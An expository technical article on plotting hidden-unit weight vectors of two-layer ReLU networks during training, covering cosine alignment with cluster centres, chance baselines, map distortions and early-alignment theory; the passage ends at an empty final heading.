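# Plotting hidden-unit weights during training to see which data directions a network learns

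## What is plotted, and how to read it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time until the output fits a set of examples. In a small network, the weights applied directly to the input come in lists the same length as the input, so researchers can plot them alongside the data. They plot the weights before training and after each epoch (one pass through the training examples) to see which directions in the data the network has learned. These plots are easy to make, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Most appear in theoretical work, where researchers generate the data themselves and know in advance which directions are worth learning.

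### The network

The usual object of study is a two-layer network:

f(x) = Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j)

The input x has d entries, say the 784 pixel values of a small image, and ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term of the sum is one hidden unit (a "neuron" in most papers). It has a weight vector w_j, a bias b_j (a single number), and a readout weight a_j that multiplies the unit's output before the sum. With two classes, the sign of f(x) is the prediction.

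The product w_j·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so w_j must have d entries, as x does, and lies in the same space as the data. If the inputs are images, a weight vector can also be shown as an image. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) prints averaged weight vectors as greyscale pictures next to the average handwritten 0 and 1. Weights in deeper layers multiply the outputs of other hidden units, so they can't be compared with the data in this way.

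A hidden unit divides the input space in two along the flat boundary where w·x + b = 0. Its output is zero on one side, and on the other it rises linearly as x moves in the direction of w, at a rate equal to the length of w. The direction of w determines which way the active side faces, and the ratio of b to the length of w determines where it begins. For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the unit is active where 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 5, its boundary is at distance 1 from the origin, and its slope is 5.

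### From saved weights to a table of cosines

A plot needs something to compare the weights with. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical kind of synthetic data with k cluster centres, all at right angles to one another and each of length √d. Each data point is a randomly chosen centre plus independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every entry. Some clusters are labelled +1 and the others −1. Real data come without such centres, so researchers have to estimate them, for instance as the average of each class.

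The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Centre the data if they need it. Pixel values are never negative, so any two raw images have a non-negative product, whatever they depict. Min and colleagues subtract the average image before training for this reason.
2. Save every weight vector before the first update, and again at chosen moments. The choice matters. In one simulation by Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, nearly all the turning happens in the first two gradient steps, and a series of snapshots that began at epoch 10 would have missed it.
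3. Divide each weight vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between each weight vector w and each centre μ, which is w·μ / (‖w‖‖μ‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. This number is the alignment of the unit with the centre.
5. Display the result, one table of units against centres for each saved moment.

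### Three displays

The most striking display is a two-dimensional map with a dot for each unit and a star for each reference direction. Shi and colleagues make theirs by multidimensional scaling, which takes the dissimilarity between every pair of vectors, here derived from their cosine, and searches for positions on the page whose distances match these dissimilarities as closely as possible. A common alternative, principal component analysis, projects the vectors onto the two directions along which they vary most. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* argues that weights are usually too high-dimensional for principal components, but it is discussing plots in which each point represents all the weights of a network at one moment, whereas the maps discussed here have one point per unit.

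The map's axes have no meaning, and rotating or mirroring it leaves every distance unchanged, so two maps computed separately for epoch 0 and epoch 5 can differ by a rotation that has nothing to do with training. Computing all the epochs in one joint map avoids this. Distortion is harder to avoid, because ten centres at right angles are all equally far from one another and a plane has room for only three equidistant points. Principal components have the same problem, because ten such centres spread equally over nine directions and the best two keep only 2/9 of the spread, about 22%. A dot next to a star on the map may or may not be next to it in the full space, so the cosine is needed to check. Shi and colleagues therefore report the largest cosine in a table alongside the picture.

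A heat map shows the table of cosines directly, with units along one side, centres along the other and colour for the value, so the vectors need not be projected into two dimensions. Each heat map covers only one moment in training, and many don't show individual units. For their network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Li and colleagues average the weight vectors of three units before taking the cosine. Such averaging can mislead. Suppose one unit points exactly at centre A and another, equally long, points exactly at centre B, at right angles to A. Their average has a cosine of 0.71 with both centres, the same result as if each unit had learned a blend of the two. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, use a variant with units along both sides. It needs no centres, and groups of units that share a direction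 appear as blocks of colour, but it cannot show what the shared direction is.

An alignment curve shows precisely when hidden units turn towards or away from one reference direction. Min and colleagues train 50 hidden units to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and plot the cosine between the units with positive readout weights and the sum of the positive examples. A line shows the cosine for the average weight vector, and a shaded band runs from the worst-aligned unit to the best. The curve starts near 0, shows good alignment after about 2,000 iterations, and drops again once the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) begins to fall. It cannot show which direction the units turned towards when it dropped, but Min and colleagues conjecture that the units had to start fitting some examples of the opposite class.

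### Why direction, and what it costs to drop length

All three displays usually throw away the length of the weight vector. The justification is a symmetry of ReLU. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so a hidden unit without a bias satisfies

a ReLU(w·x) = (a/α) ReLU(αw·x)

If a unit's weight vector w becomes ten times longer and its readout weight a becomes ten times smaller, the network still computes the same function. The same is true of a unit with a bias if the bias grows by the same factor as w. The length of w alone therefore carries no information about the function. Rescaling does not change the direction of w or the product |a|·‖w‖, which is the slope of the unit's contribution to the output. Xu and colleagues point out that, by the same identity, two bias-free units with the same direction can merge into one.

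The argument has conditions that common set-ups violate. Li and colleagues train only the first layer and fix the readout weights, so these cannot shrink to offset a longer w, and its length matters. Shi and colleagues use a ReLU capped at 1, for which the symmetry fails once a unit reaches the cap; they choose cosines because their theory concerns directions. Min and colleagues analyse idealised training that takes infinitely small steps and starts with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ for every unit. That equality then holds throughout training, so a unit's slope is ‖w_j‖², and the length left out of the plot measures how much the unit contributes.

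*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes a small network trained with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). Every unit that still responds to some training input joins one of a few shared directions. The dead units, which respond to none, stay scattered in direction while their lengths shrink towards zero. A direction-only map would draw these dead units with dots as large as the others, so the network would look only partly organised even though its working units are fully organised. Drawing each dot with an area proportional to |a|·‖w‖ would fix most of this. For networks with a single input number, Xu and colleagues instead treat the input weight and the bias as a two-entry vector and plot its angle against its length.

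### How much alignment chance produces

Before training, the weight vectors are random, so they are never exactly at right angles to a given centre. Researchers usually draw initial weights from a normal distribution with equal spread in every entry, which favours no direction. We can therefore rotate the coordinates so that the centre lies along the first axis. The cosine between a weight vector and the centre is then the first entry u₁ of a random vector u of length 1. The squares of the d entries of u sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. Since u₁ averages 0, its standard deviation is 1/√d.

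That gives 0.1 at d = 100, 0.045 at d = 500 and 0.010 at d = 9,216. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution exactly and finds it nearly normal from about five dimensions up.

Readers of a plot, however, notice the best-aligned unit, and the best of many random units is better aligned than a typical one. A standard normal variable stays below 2.83 with probability 0.9977, and 0.9977^300 is about one half. So the largest of 300 random alignments exceeds 2.83 standard deviations half the time, and its average is about 2.9. That average corresponds to a cosine of 0.29 at d = 100, 0.13 at d = 500 and 0.03 at d = 9,216. A heat map of 300 random units against ten centres has 3,000 cells, and its largest entry typically reaches 3.5 standard deviations, or a cosine of 0.16 at d = 500.

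One of Shi and colleagues' comparison models provides a check on the formula because its first layer stays frozen at random values. The layer has 600 units, but half are copies of the other half, which leaves 300 distinct directions. The best cosine with the target direction is 0.114 at d = 500, a little under the expected 0.13, and 0.354 at d = 100, which is high (chance would produce a value that large about once in 25 tries). A third value, from a run with unbalanced classes at d = 500, does not fit the formula. The best cosine there is 0.293, or six and a half standard deviations, and class balance cannot explain it because the frozen weights are never trained. Computing the baseline from the weights saved at initialisation is safer than trusting the formula alone.

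A cosine can also be far above chance when most of the weight vector's squared length lies off the reference direction. Shi and colleagues call a cosine of 0.6 very significant for the filters of an image network, which have 9,216 entries each. Compared with random directions it is significant, at 58 standard deviations above the mean. But the square of the cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the reference direction, so at 0.6 that share is 36%, and the angle is still 53 degrees.

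The baseline shifts during training. Each gradient update adds multiples of data points to a weight vector, which pulls it towards the few directions that the data occupy. Suppose a unit is a random mixture of ten centres at right angles to one another. Its typical cosine with each centre is 1/√10, or 0.32. In 3,072 dimensions that is more than seventeen standard deviations above the initial baseline, even though the unit has no systematic preference for any centre. To show that a unit prefers one centre, a plot must compare its cosine with that centre against its cosines with the others.

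### Five claims to keep apart

None of these conclusions implies the next, though a convincing plot can suggest all five: that the weights moved, that they point at a cluster centre, that the unit responds to that cluster, that the network relies on the unit, and that the network generalises.

Movement is the easiest thing to establish. Xu and colleagues divide the distance between the current and initial weights by the length of the initial weights. In lazy training, this ratio stays near zero even though the network fits its data. A large ratio does not show that the weights changed direction, since a vector can grow tenfold without turning. Checking whether a vector points at a centre requires the cosines and their baselines.

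Whether the unit responds to the cluster also depends on the bias and the noise. In the synthetic data of Li and colleagues, d = 3,072 and each cluster centre has length √3,072, or about 55. For a weight vector of length 1, an input from a cluster therefore gives w·x of about 55 times the cosine, plus noise of standard deviation 1. With no bias, a cosine of 0.1 puts the average input 5.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so the unit fires on practically the whole cluster, even though its cell on a heat map would look almost blank. But a perfectly aligned unit with a bias of −60 hardly ever fires.

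A unit may respond strongly to the data without affecting the output. Shi and colleagues start training with every unit paired with an identical copy whose readout weight has the opposite sign, so the network initially outputs exactly zero for every input even though many units respond. Plots of first-layer weights omit the readout weights, so they cannot show this cancellation. Removing units and measuring the change in the output (ablation) can reveal it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the units' outputs, tests only what someone could decode from those outputs.

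The plot doesn't show how well the network generalises, because it contains only weights and centres, with no new examples. With new examples, one could measure two kinds of accuracy that Li and colleagues distinguish. Clean accuracy is the share of new inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size.

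## Two classes: why hidden units turn towards the data

Hidden units can turn a long way before a network's predictions improve. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, saw this in networks with a single input. Each hidden unit in such a network puts a kink in the output at the input value where the unit switches on. The kinks slid together into a few shared positions while the loss stayed roughly constant, and the loss fell only afterwards. A unit with weight w and bias b has its kink at −b/w, so units that share a kink have (w, b) vectors along the same line. Maennel and colleagues also analysed inputs of any dimension. They found that, as the starting weights approach zero, the units converge to a finite set of directions that depends on the training data and not on the size of the network.

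A result in the limit of vanishing weights doesn't show how small the weights must be or how long the hidden units take to turn towards the data. Min and colleagues answer both questions for two well-separated classes.

### The direction equation

Take the two-layer network without biases, n data points x_i with labels y_i of +1 or −1, and the exponential loss, which is the sum of exp(−y_i f(x_i)) over the points. A point that leaves a unit at zero has no effect on the unit's weights, because a small change in w_j leaves the output at zero. A point that activates the unit (w_j·x_i > 0) pushes w_j by a_j y_i x_i exp(−y_i f(x_i)). While all the weights are tiny, f(x_i) is close to 0 and the exponential factor is close to 1. For infinitely small training steps this gives

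dw_j/dt ≈ a_j x_a(w_j), where x_a(w_j) = Σ y_i x_i over the points that activate unit j

So x_a is a sum over the active points, with a plus sign for positive points and a minus sign for negative ones. It doesn't depend on the other units, so each unit moves as if it were alone.

Part of this motion lengthens w_j and part turns it. Let u_j be w_j divided by its length, and let P remove from a vector its component along w_j. If |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ at the start, as Min and colleagues assume, the two parts are

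du_j/dt ≈ sign(a_j) P x_a(w_j)

d(log ‖w_j‖)/dt ≈ sign(a_j) u_j·x_a(w_j)

A unit turns towards x_a if its readout weight is positive and away from x_a if it is negative. Neither right-hand side contains the length of w_j, so turning takes equally long whether the weights start at 10⁻³ or at 10⁻⁶. The length grows exponentially, however, and takes longer to become large the smaller it starts. With a small enough initialisation, the units therefore finish turning before any weight vector is long enough to affect the output.

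The first of the two equations also shows why there are few directions. Under this equation, each unit's direction moves on the unit sphere towards larger values of G(w) = Σ y_i ReLU(w·x_i), or towards smaller values if the readout weight is negative. The directions stop at local maxima and minima of G. G is linear within any region where the same points stay active, so each region contains at most one of these stopping points. Maennel and colleagues observed far fewer directions than regions.

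### One unit, step by step

Suppose the positive points are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the negative point is (−1, −1). A unit with a positive readout weight starts along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees below the horizontal axis. Its dot products with the three points are 1.2, −0.6 and −0.2. Only (2, 1) activates it, so x_a = (2, 1), and the unit turns anticlockwise towards that point.

When the unit reaches 27 degrees below the axis, its product with (1, 2) also becomes positive. Now x_a = (3, 3), and the unit turns towards (1, 1). No further point switches on or off, so it settles there. Its cosine with the sum of the positive points has risen from 0.11 to 1, and its cosine with each of the two points is 0.95. A heat map with one column for each point would show two cells with nearly full colour, although the unit does not point exactly at either point.

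In two dimensions the equations have an exact solution. The second point activates the unit at time 0.11, and the unit comes within 5 degrees of (1, 1) at time 0.77, after about 385 gradient steps of size 0.002. By then its length has grown twelvefold. If its length started at 10⁻⁶, its contribution to the output is still below 10⁻⁹ at that point, and its length reaches 1 only at about time 3.4. If its length started at 0.5, the same solution puts the unit 33 degrees from (1, 1) when its length reaches 1. Its output on (2, 1) is then above 2, so the assumption that f is near 0 no longer holds.

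A unit with the same starting direction but a negative readout weight turns clockwise instead. It becomes active on (−1, −1), then becomes inactive on (2, 1), and ends up pointing along (−1, −1).

### S+, S− and the dead region

Min and colleagues group a unit's directions by which training points activate it. In the region S+, every positive point activates the unit and no negative point does. In S−, every negative point activates it and no positive point does. In S_dead, no training point activates it. The unit in the example entered S+ when (1, 2) activated it.

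They assume that any two points of the same class have a positive inner product and any two points of opposite classes have a negative one. *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, by Phuong and Lampert (2021), uses nearly the same condition under the name orthogonal separability. This condition restricts how activations can change. When a point lies on a unit's boundary, the push from x_a has a known sign, so a unit with a positive readout weight can gain positive points and lose negative ones, but never the reverse. After at most n changes, the unit must be in S+ or S_dead, and it can't leave either. If at least one positive point activates the unit at the start, it keeps that point and ends in S+.

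A unit in S_dead has a zero gradient for both its weight vector and its readout weight, so neither changes for the rest of training. Whether S_dead exists depends on the data. The three points in the example surround the origin, so every direction has a positive product with at least one of them and no unit can die. Without the negative point, S_dead would cover 143 of the 360 degrees, and about 40% of randomly drawn units would be dead from the start.

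Dead units still appear on a direction-only map, although their directions carry no information about what the network learned. Weight decay would shrink their weight vectors but not turn them, so a dot that doesn't move in any epoch of a joint map may well be a dead unit. Computing the products of its weight vector with all the training points shows whether it is.

### The theorem and its price

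Let μ be the smallest cosine between any y_i x_i and y_j x_j. The data assumption holds exactly when μ is positive, and in the example μ is 0.8. Min and colleagues prove the following for a network with h hidden units and starting weights of scale ε.

- By a time of order log n / √μ, every unit with a positive readout weight is in S+ or S_dead, every unit with a negative one is in S− or S_dead, and all of them remain there.
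- If S+ and S− each contain at least one unit, the loss eventually falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t.
- The stable rank of the first-layer weight matrix ends at 2 or below. This is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, and it measures roughly how many directions the weight vectors fill.

The condition in the second item is easy to meet. A random unit with a positive readout weight has at least a 50% chance of starting active on some positive point. With 25 such units, the chance that none reaches S+ is therefore at most 2⁻²⁵, about 3 in 100 million.

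The logarithm in the first item comes from adding up waiting times. A unit with k active points takes a time of order 1/(k√μ) at most before its next change, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is about log n. The direction equation itself is accurate only until a time of order (1/n) log(1/(√h ε)), when the outputs stop being negligible. Turning has to finish before then, which requires

ε of order (1/√h) exp(−(n/√μ) log n) or smaller

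For 100 points with μ = 0.25, and ignoring the constants that the formula leaves out, the exponential is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to store in standard double precision. The theorem explains why the turning comes first, but it doesn't cover the training runs that people plot, so evidence about those has to come from experiments.

In the experiments, much larger starting weights are enough. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on five points several times, each time starting from the same random weights multiplied by a different factor λ. The fitted curve was wavy at λ = 0.8 and already looked piecewise linear at λ = 0.1. Phuong and Lampert multiplied their starting weights by 0.05 and trained 100 units on 500 examples in 20 dimensions with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. All but two of the trained weight matrix's singular values were effectively zero.

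Biases make the data condition slightly stricter. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) points out that adding a bias to every unit is the same as appending a 1 to every data point. This raises the inner product of any two points by 1, so two points of opposite classes whose inner product was −0.5 would now have an inner product of 0.5 and break the assumption. If all the inputs are long, the extra 1 makes little difference.

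### Fifty units on toy data and on digits

Min and colleagues first test the theory in two dimensions, with 50 units, normally distributed starting weights with standard deviation 10⁻⁶, and a step size of 0.002. At initialisation, the units point in all directions. Around the end of the alignment phase, every unit is in S+, S− or S_dead, and those not in S_dead point along x₊ (the sum of the positive points) or x₋ (the sum of the negative points). These units then grow in length, and the loss drops sharply twice.

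*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that such a staircase occurs for inputs at right angles to one another and the squared loss. One group of units grows and fits its class while the others stay near zero, and then the second group does the same. In the worked example, the groups grow at different times because the positive points sum to a vector of length 4.2, while the single negative point has length 1.4. The units along (1, 1) therefore grow three times as fast as those along (−1, −1). Starting from length 10⁻⁶, the first group reaches length 1 at about time 3.4 and the second at about time 9.8. A plot made at time 5 would show both groups perfectly aligned, although the network would have fitted only the positive points.

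The handwritten-digit run from the previous section uses the same starting scale and has the same order of events. The units align at about 2,000 iterations, and the weights begin to grow and the loss begins to fall roughly a thousand iterations later. In between, the plot looks finished but the loss has hardly moved. Accuracy does not lag behind the plot in the same way. Under the theorem's data assumption, once the units are in S+ and S−, the output has the correct sign on every training point, even where the output is small. A network with a tidy plot and a flat loss may therefore already classify every training point correctly.

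The stable rank in this run ends close to 1, although the theorem allows 2. Min and colleagues attribute this to x₊ and x₋ pointing in almost opposite directions. In fact, x₋ equals −x₊ exactly, because centring the images makes all the data sum to zero. The cosine of any unit with x₋ is therefore minus its cosine with x₊. Because the two reference directions lie on one axis, the plot can't show whether the network learned anything about 0s beyond their difference from 1s.

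### Training only the first layer

Some studies fix every readout weight at +1 or −1 and train only the first layer. When Min and colleagues repeat the digit experiment this way, again starting from 10⁻⁶, the training loss still becomes small, but the two phases disappear.

The difference arises because, with |a_j| = 1, the gradient on a weight vector no longer shrinks with the vector's length, so a tiny vector turns almost at once and grows at the same time. In the worked example, the first step of size 0.002 adds (0.004, 0.002) to a vector of length about 10⁻⁶, which then points towards (2, 1). Ten steps later it is within 1 degree of (1, 1), and its output on (2, 1) is already 0.19. When both layers train, a unit at the same stage of alignment contributes only about 10⁻⁸. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) has a lemma with similar scaling for a pair of units, in which the time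 to align is proportional to the initial length of the weight vectors.

The units in the example end up in the same direction under both schemes, so they align even when the first phase is missing. Because that phase can be missing, the flat stretch of the loss can't be used as a general signal for when to take a snapshot.

### The direction keeps moving after alignment

Early alignment with the sum of a class's points need not last. Phuong and Lampert prove that in the limit of training on separable data, each live unit converges to a max-margin direction. For the positive class, this is the direction of the shortest vector w with w·x_i ≥ 1 for every positive point. Unlike the sum, it depends only on the positive points with the smallest w·x_i.

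In the worked example the two directions coincide. If (2, 1) appears three times in the data, however, the sum becomes (7, 5), at 35.5 degrees, and the max-margin direction stays at 45 degrees. Units would first align with the sum and later drift 9.5 degrees away, which would lower their cosine with it from 1 to 0.986. (The proof requires the examples nearest the margin in each class to span the whole input space, which a single negative point can't do. Phuong and Lampert think the requirement could be dropped.)

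This is a second possible reason for the drop in the digit run's alignment curve, which Min and colleagues attribute to units having to fit some examples of the other class. Also plotting the cosine with the max-margin direction would help distinguish the two explanations, since under pure drift that cosine should rise as the alignment curve falls. Phuong and Lampert measure it at the end of their 20-dimensional run and find it is above 0.9 for most units. They don't compare it with the cosine to the sum, so their experiment is stronger evidence that the units share two directions than it is for which directions those are.

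### When the classes are less well separated

Min and colleagues also test smaller values of μ, using two positive data points in the plane. At μ ≈ 0.1, all the live units with positive readout weights reach S+, as predicted. At μ ≈ 0.001, some are still aligned with a single data point after 7,000 iterations, and one remains outside S+ after 21,000.

When the points are exactly at right angles, some units stay at a single point. A unit that only (1, 0) activates turns towards (1, 0), and its dot product with (0, 1) rises towards zero but stays negative, so (0, 1) never activates it. The map then shows three groups, one at each point and one at their sum. Min and colleagues find that only the group at the sum grows and fits the data. The growth rates are 1 for the single-point groups and √2 for the group at the sum. By the time a unit at the sum has grown from 10⁻⁶ to length 1, a unit at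 a single point has reached only about 0.02, and its slope |a|·‖w‖ is about 0.0003. The single-point units therefore contribute almost nothing to the network's output, but someone looking only at directions would conclude that the network had learned each point separately.

Orthogonal data also make S+ hard to reach. The proof by Boursier and colleagues relies on units that start active on every point of their class. If a class has 20 orthogonal points, a random unit is active on all of them with a probability of about one in a million. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) also proves early alignment for orthogonal data, and follows the network as it learns in increments.

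In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) treat general data and replace the limit of Maennel and colleagues with a finite starting scale. The required scale depends on the data but not on the number of units. Their main technical condition is that G has no saddle points, because a unit can turn arbitrarily slowly near one.

They also prove that alignment can stop a network from fitting its data. This can happen with only three points, for instance inputs −0.95, 0 and 0.95 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1, where each input is extended by a 1 to allow for a bias. Two hidden units can fit these exactly, as ReLU(x + 0.05) + ReLU(−x + 0.05). But all three targets are positive, so G has a single peak, and every live unit with a positive readout weight turns towards it. These units then point the same way and all three points activate them,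 so together they compute a straight line. Adding a unit with a negative readout weight would only increase the loss, so no new direction appears. The network converges to the least-squares line, which predicts 0.7 for every input, and stays there however many units it has and however long it trains. The weight plot would show near-perfect alignment throughout.

Maennel and colleagues had already noted that, with small but realistic initial weights, some units are still in other regions when the loss begins to fall, and that these can fit what the first group missed. In that case, these later units allow the network to finish fitting the data, even though they look like incomplete learning on the map.

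*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) extends the theory to random training steps and to data without separate classes. It trains both layers on normally distributed inputs, one randomly drawn example at a time, with targets from a fixed "teacher" function. In a run with 1,000 units in two dimensions, the units first turn towards one of two opposite directions, depending on the sign of their readout weights, while the loss changes little. In 20 dimensions, with 4, 16 or 64 units and 20 runs for each width, the starting weights predict how much each unit will contribute once the network fits the data. The growth equation suggests why. Units that share a direction grow by the same factor, so if one is twice as long as another when they align, it stays twice as long. With balanced layers, the longer unit contributes four times as much,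 but a plot of directions alone shows both units at the same point.

All these proofs are for networks with a single hidden layer. Phuong and Lampert trained a four-layer residual network (each middle layer adds its output to its input) on their separable data, and the rows of the first three weight matrices again lined up along two main directions. They could not identify those directions beyond the first layer. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey that covers early alignment, calls the extension to more than two layers "widely open".

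## Sixteen clusters: what a map of weights and centres shows

In the digit runs, each class had a single sum for its units to turn towards. Shi and colleagues also tried a harder problem where each class consists of many clusters and the nearest neighbours of every cluster belong to the other class. They plotted the weight vectors and the cluster centres on one map.

### The experiment

Each input is a sum of k patterns with random signs, plus noise:

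x = ε₁M₁ + … + ε_kM_k + g, with label y = ε₁ε₂⋯ε_k

The patterns M₁, …, M_k have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each sign ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and g is normal noise with variance σ_r²k/d in every entry. The label is the parity of the signs, which is +1 if an even number are negative and −1 otherwise. Four patterns have 16 combinations of signs, so there are 16 clusters centred at the corners of a four-dimensional cube, eight for each label.

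Shi and colleagues train a two-layer network with 800 hidden units, and describe the training only as typical practice. Their map shows weight vectors as blue dots, centres of positive clusters in red and centres of negative clusters in orange. They expected the units to learn the directions of the centres. They conclude from the map that some units do, and that every centre has some units covering it.

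The paper doesn't define "covered". It also gives no alignments, accuracy or count of units that lie near no centre for this experiment, so the map is the only evidence for its interpretation. The geometry of the data shows how large those numbers would have to be. The first four rows of the table below are the paper's settings, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
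|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Patterns k | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Clusters | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Noise level σ_r | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cosine between neighbouring centres | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Typical cosine of a data point with its own centre | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Average best cosine of a random unit with any centre | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| The same for a random unit within the span of the patterns | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

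### How close is close?

In the first setting, every centre has length 2, and two centres that differ in h of their four signs have a cosine of (4 − 2h)/4. Each centre therefore has four neighbours at a cosine of 0.5, six centres at right angles, four at −0.5 and one directly opposite. Changing one sign changes the label, so all four neighbours have the other label.

The noise in an input has an expected squared length of σ_r²k, which is 4 here, the same as the squared length of the centre. A data point is therefore about 45 degrees from its centre (a cosine of 0.71). The clusters are still easy to tell apart, because the noise spreads over 100 dimensions and only the four pattern directions matter for the label. The signal along each of these directions is ±1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.

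A unit that had copied one training point would thus have a cosine of about 0.71 with a centre. A unit halfway between two neighbouring centres has a higher cosine, 0.87, with both, even though those centres have opposite labels. For example, it might point along M₁ + M₂ + M₃ and have no component along the fourth pattern.

Even 0.87 is close to what random directions would give once gradient updates have moved the weight vectors into the four-dimensional span of the patterns. If a unit's direction within the span is (u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄), its best cosine with any centre is (|u₁| + |u₂| + |u₃| + |u₄|)/2. For a random direction, each |u_i| averages 4/(3π), or 0.42, so the best cosine averages 0.85. The average alignment could therefore rise from 0.16 to 0.85 during training even if the weight vectors moved no more toward the centres than toward other directions in the span.

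Coverage is weak evidence for the same reason. A random direction in the span has a 0.67% chance of a cosine above 0.95 with a given centre. With 800 random units, each centre would have about five that close, and the closest would typically reach 0.98. So even the largest cosine, which Shi and colleagues report for other simulations, would not show whether the network had learned the centres here.

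The share of units close to some centre is more informative. If all 800 units had random directions in the span, about 11% would have a cosine above 0.95 with one of the 16 centres. A share of 50% would be strong evidence that units had turned towards the centres. Interpreting a low share also requires knowing the fraction of each weight vector's squared length that lies in the span. This fraction is about 4% at initialisation. A unit that stays near 4% has learned hardly anything, whereas a unit that has moved into the span but lies between centres has learned which patterns matter.

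### What the flat map does to these distances

The four neighbours of any centre are at right angles to one another and equally far apart, but a plane can hold at most three equidistant points. Among any four points in a plane, the largest distance is at least √2 times the smallest, so some of these equal distances must appear at least 41% longer than others on the map. This distortion occurs around all 16 centres, even before any weight vectors are plotted.

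The problem is easy to see with principal components. The centres spread equally over four dimensions, so a plane keeps at most half of their spread, and any two directions in their span do equally well. If the map uses M₁ and M₂, the 16 centres fall on four spots, each with two red and two orange centres on top of one another. A weight vector with components of 0.5 along M₁ and M₂ lands on one of these spots, whatever its other components are. Its cosine with a particular centre there can be anything from 0 to 1. If its other components all lie outside the span, its cosine with each of the four centres at that spot is 0.5.

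Shi and colleagues use multidimensional scaling for their simulations. With 800 units and 16 centres, the method has to fit the distances between 332,520 pairs of points. About 96% of these pairs consist of two units. Less than 4% (12,800) consist of a unit and a centre, and only these are relevant to the claim. If every pair counts equally, the method can misplace the centres badly with little effect on the overall fit.

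A different mapping method would have other faults. t-SNE is designed to keep close points close and constrains distant ones much less. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cites a proof that it keeps well-separated clusters apart, so tight groups of units would probably still appear separate. But the same textbook warns that the result depends on the starting positions and the settings. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can produce clusters that are not in the data, a serious fault in a map meant to show whether units have clustered. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that the method can also put points close together that are far apart in the original space.

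Better software won't remove the difficulty entirely. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) finds that a plot can need many dimensions to show which points are neighbours and which are not, even when the data have very pronounced clusters. No map is needed to see how many units have aligned with a centre. A histogram of each unit's largest cosine with any centre, drawn for the initial weights and again for the trained ones, would show this.

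### Same weights, different predictions

Even if the histogram showed every unit exactly on a centre, it would not determine what the network computes. Shi and colleagues describe the labels as roughly equivalent to a network with one ReLU unit on each centre, no biases, and readout weights that match the sign of their cluster's label. We can check this description by hand.

Let the weight vectors be the centres themselves and the readout weights +1 or −1, and feed in the centre of a positive cluster. With four patterns:

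- the cluster's own unit receives 4 and adds 4 to the output;
- the four neighbouring units receive 2 each, and because their readout weights are negative they subtract 8 in total;
- the other eleven units receive 0 or less and add nothing.

The output is −4 for a positive cluster and, with all the signs reversed, +4 for a negative one, so this network gets all 16 centres wrong. With five patterns, the cluster's own unit adds 5, its five neighbours subtract 3 each, and the ten units two signs away add 1 each. The total is 0, so the network makes no prediction at any centre.

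Adding a bias of −2 for four patterns, or −3 for five, fixes both, because the neighbouring units then receive exactly 0 and only the cluster's own unit contributes. The table gives the output at a centre multiplied by the cluster's label, so a positive number means a correct prediction.

| Network with one unit on each centre | Four patterns | Five patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Readout sign equal to the label, no bias | −4 | 0 |
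| Readout sign opposite to the label, no bias | +4 | 0 |
| Readout sign equal to the label, bias −2 or −3 | +2 | +2 |

All three networks have the same map, heat map and alignment of 1 for every unit. The networks in the first and third rows also have the same readout weights. With four patterns and readout signs equal to the labels, a network misclassifies every centre at a bias of −1 and classifies every centre correctly at −1.5, with the change occurring at −4/3. A weight map therefore needs the biases and readout signs alongside it, for instance by colouring each dot by its readout sign and listing which clusters activate the unit.

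*Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) analyses networks with a bias. Its proof for Gaussian clusters compares the trained network with one that has a unit on each centre. Each of these units has a readout sign equal to its cluster's label and a threshold high enough to keep it inactive on other clusters. But the proof requires the cosine between any two centres to be at most 1/(2r) for r clusters, which is about 0.03 for 16 clusters. Neighbouring centres here have a cosine of 0.5, so the guarantee does not cover the experiment on the map.

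### Which signs would training find?

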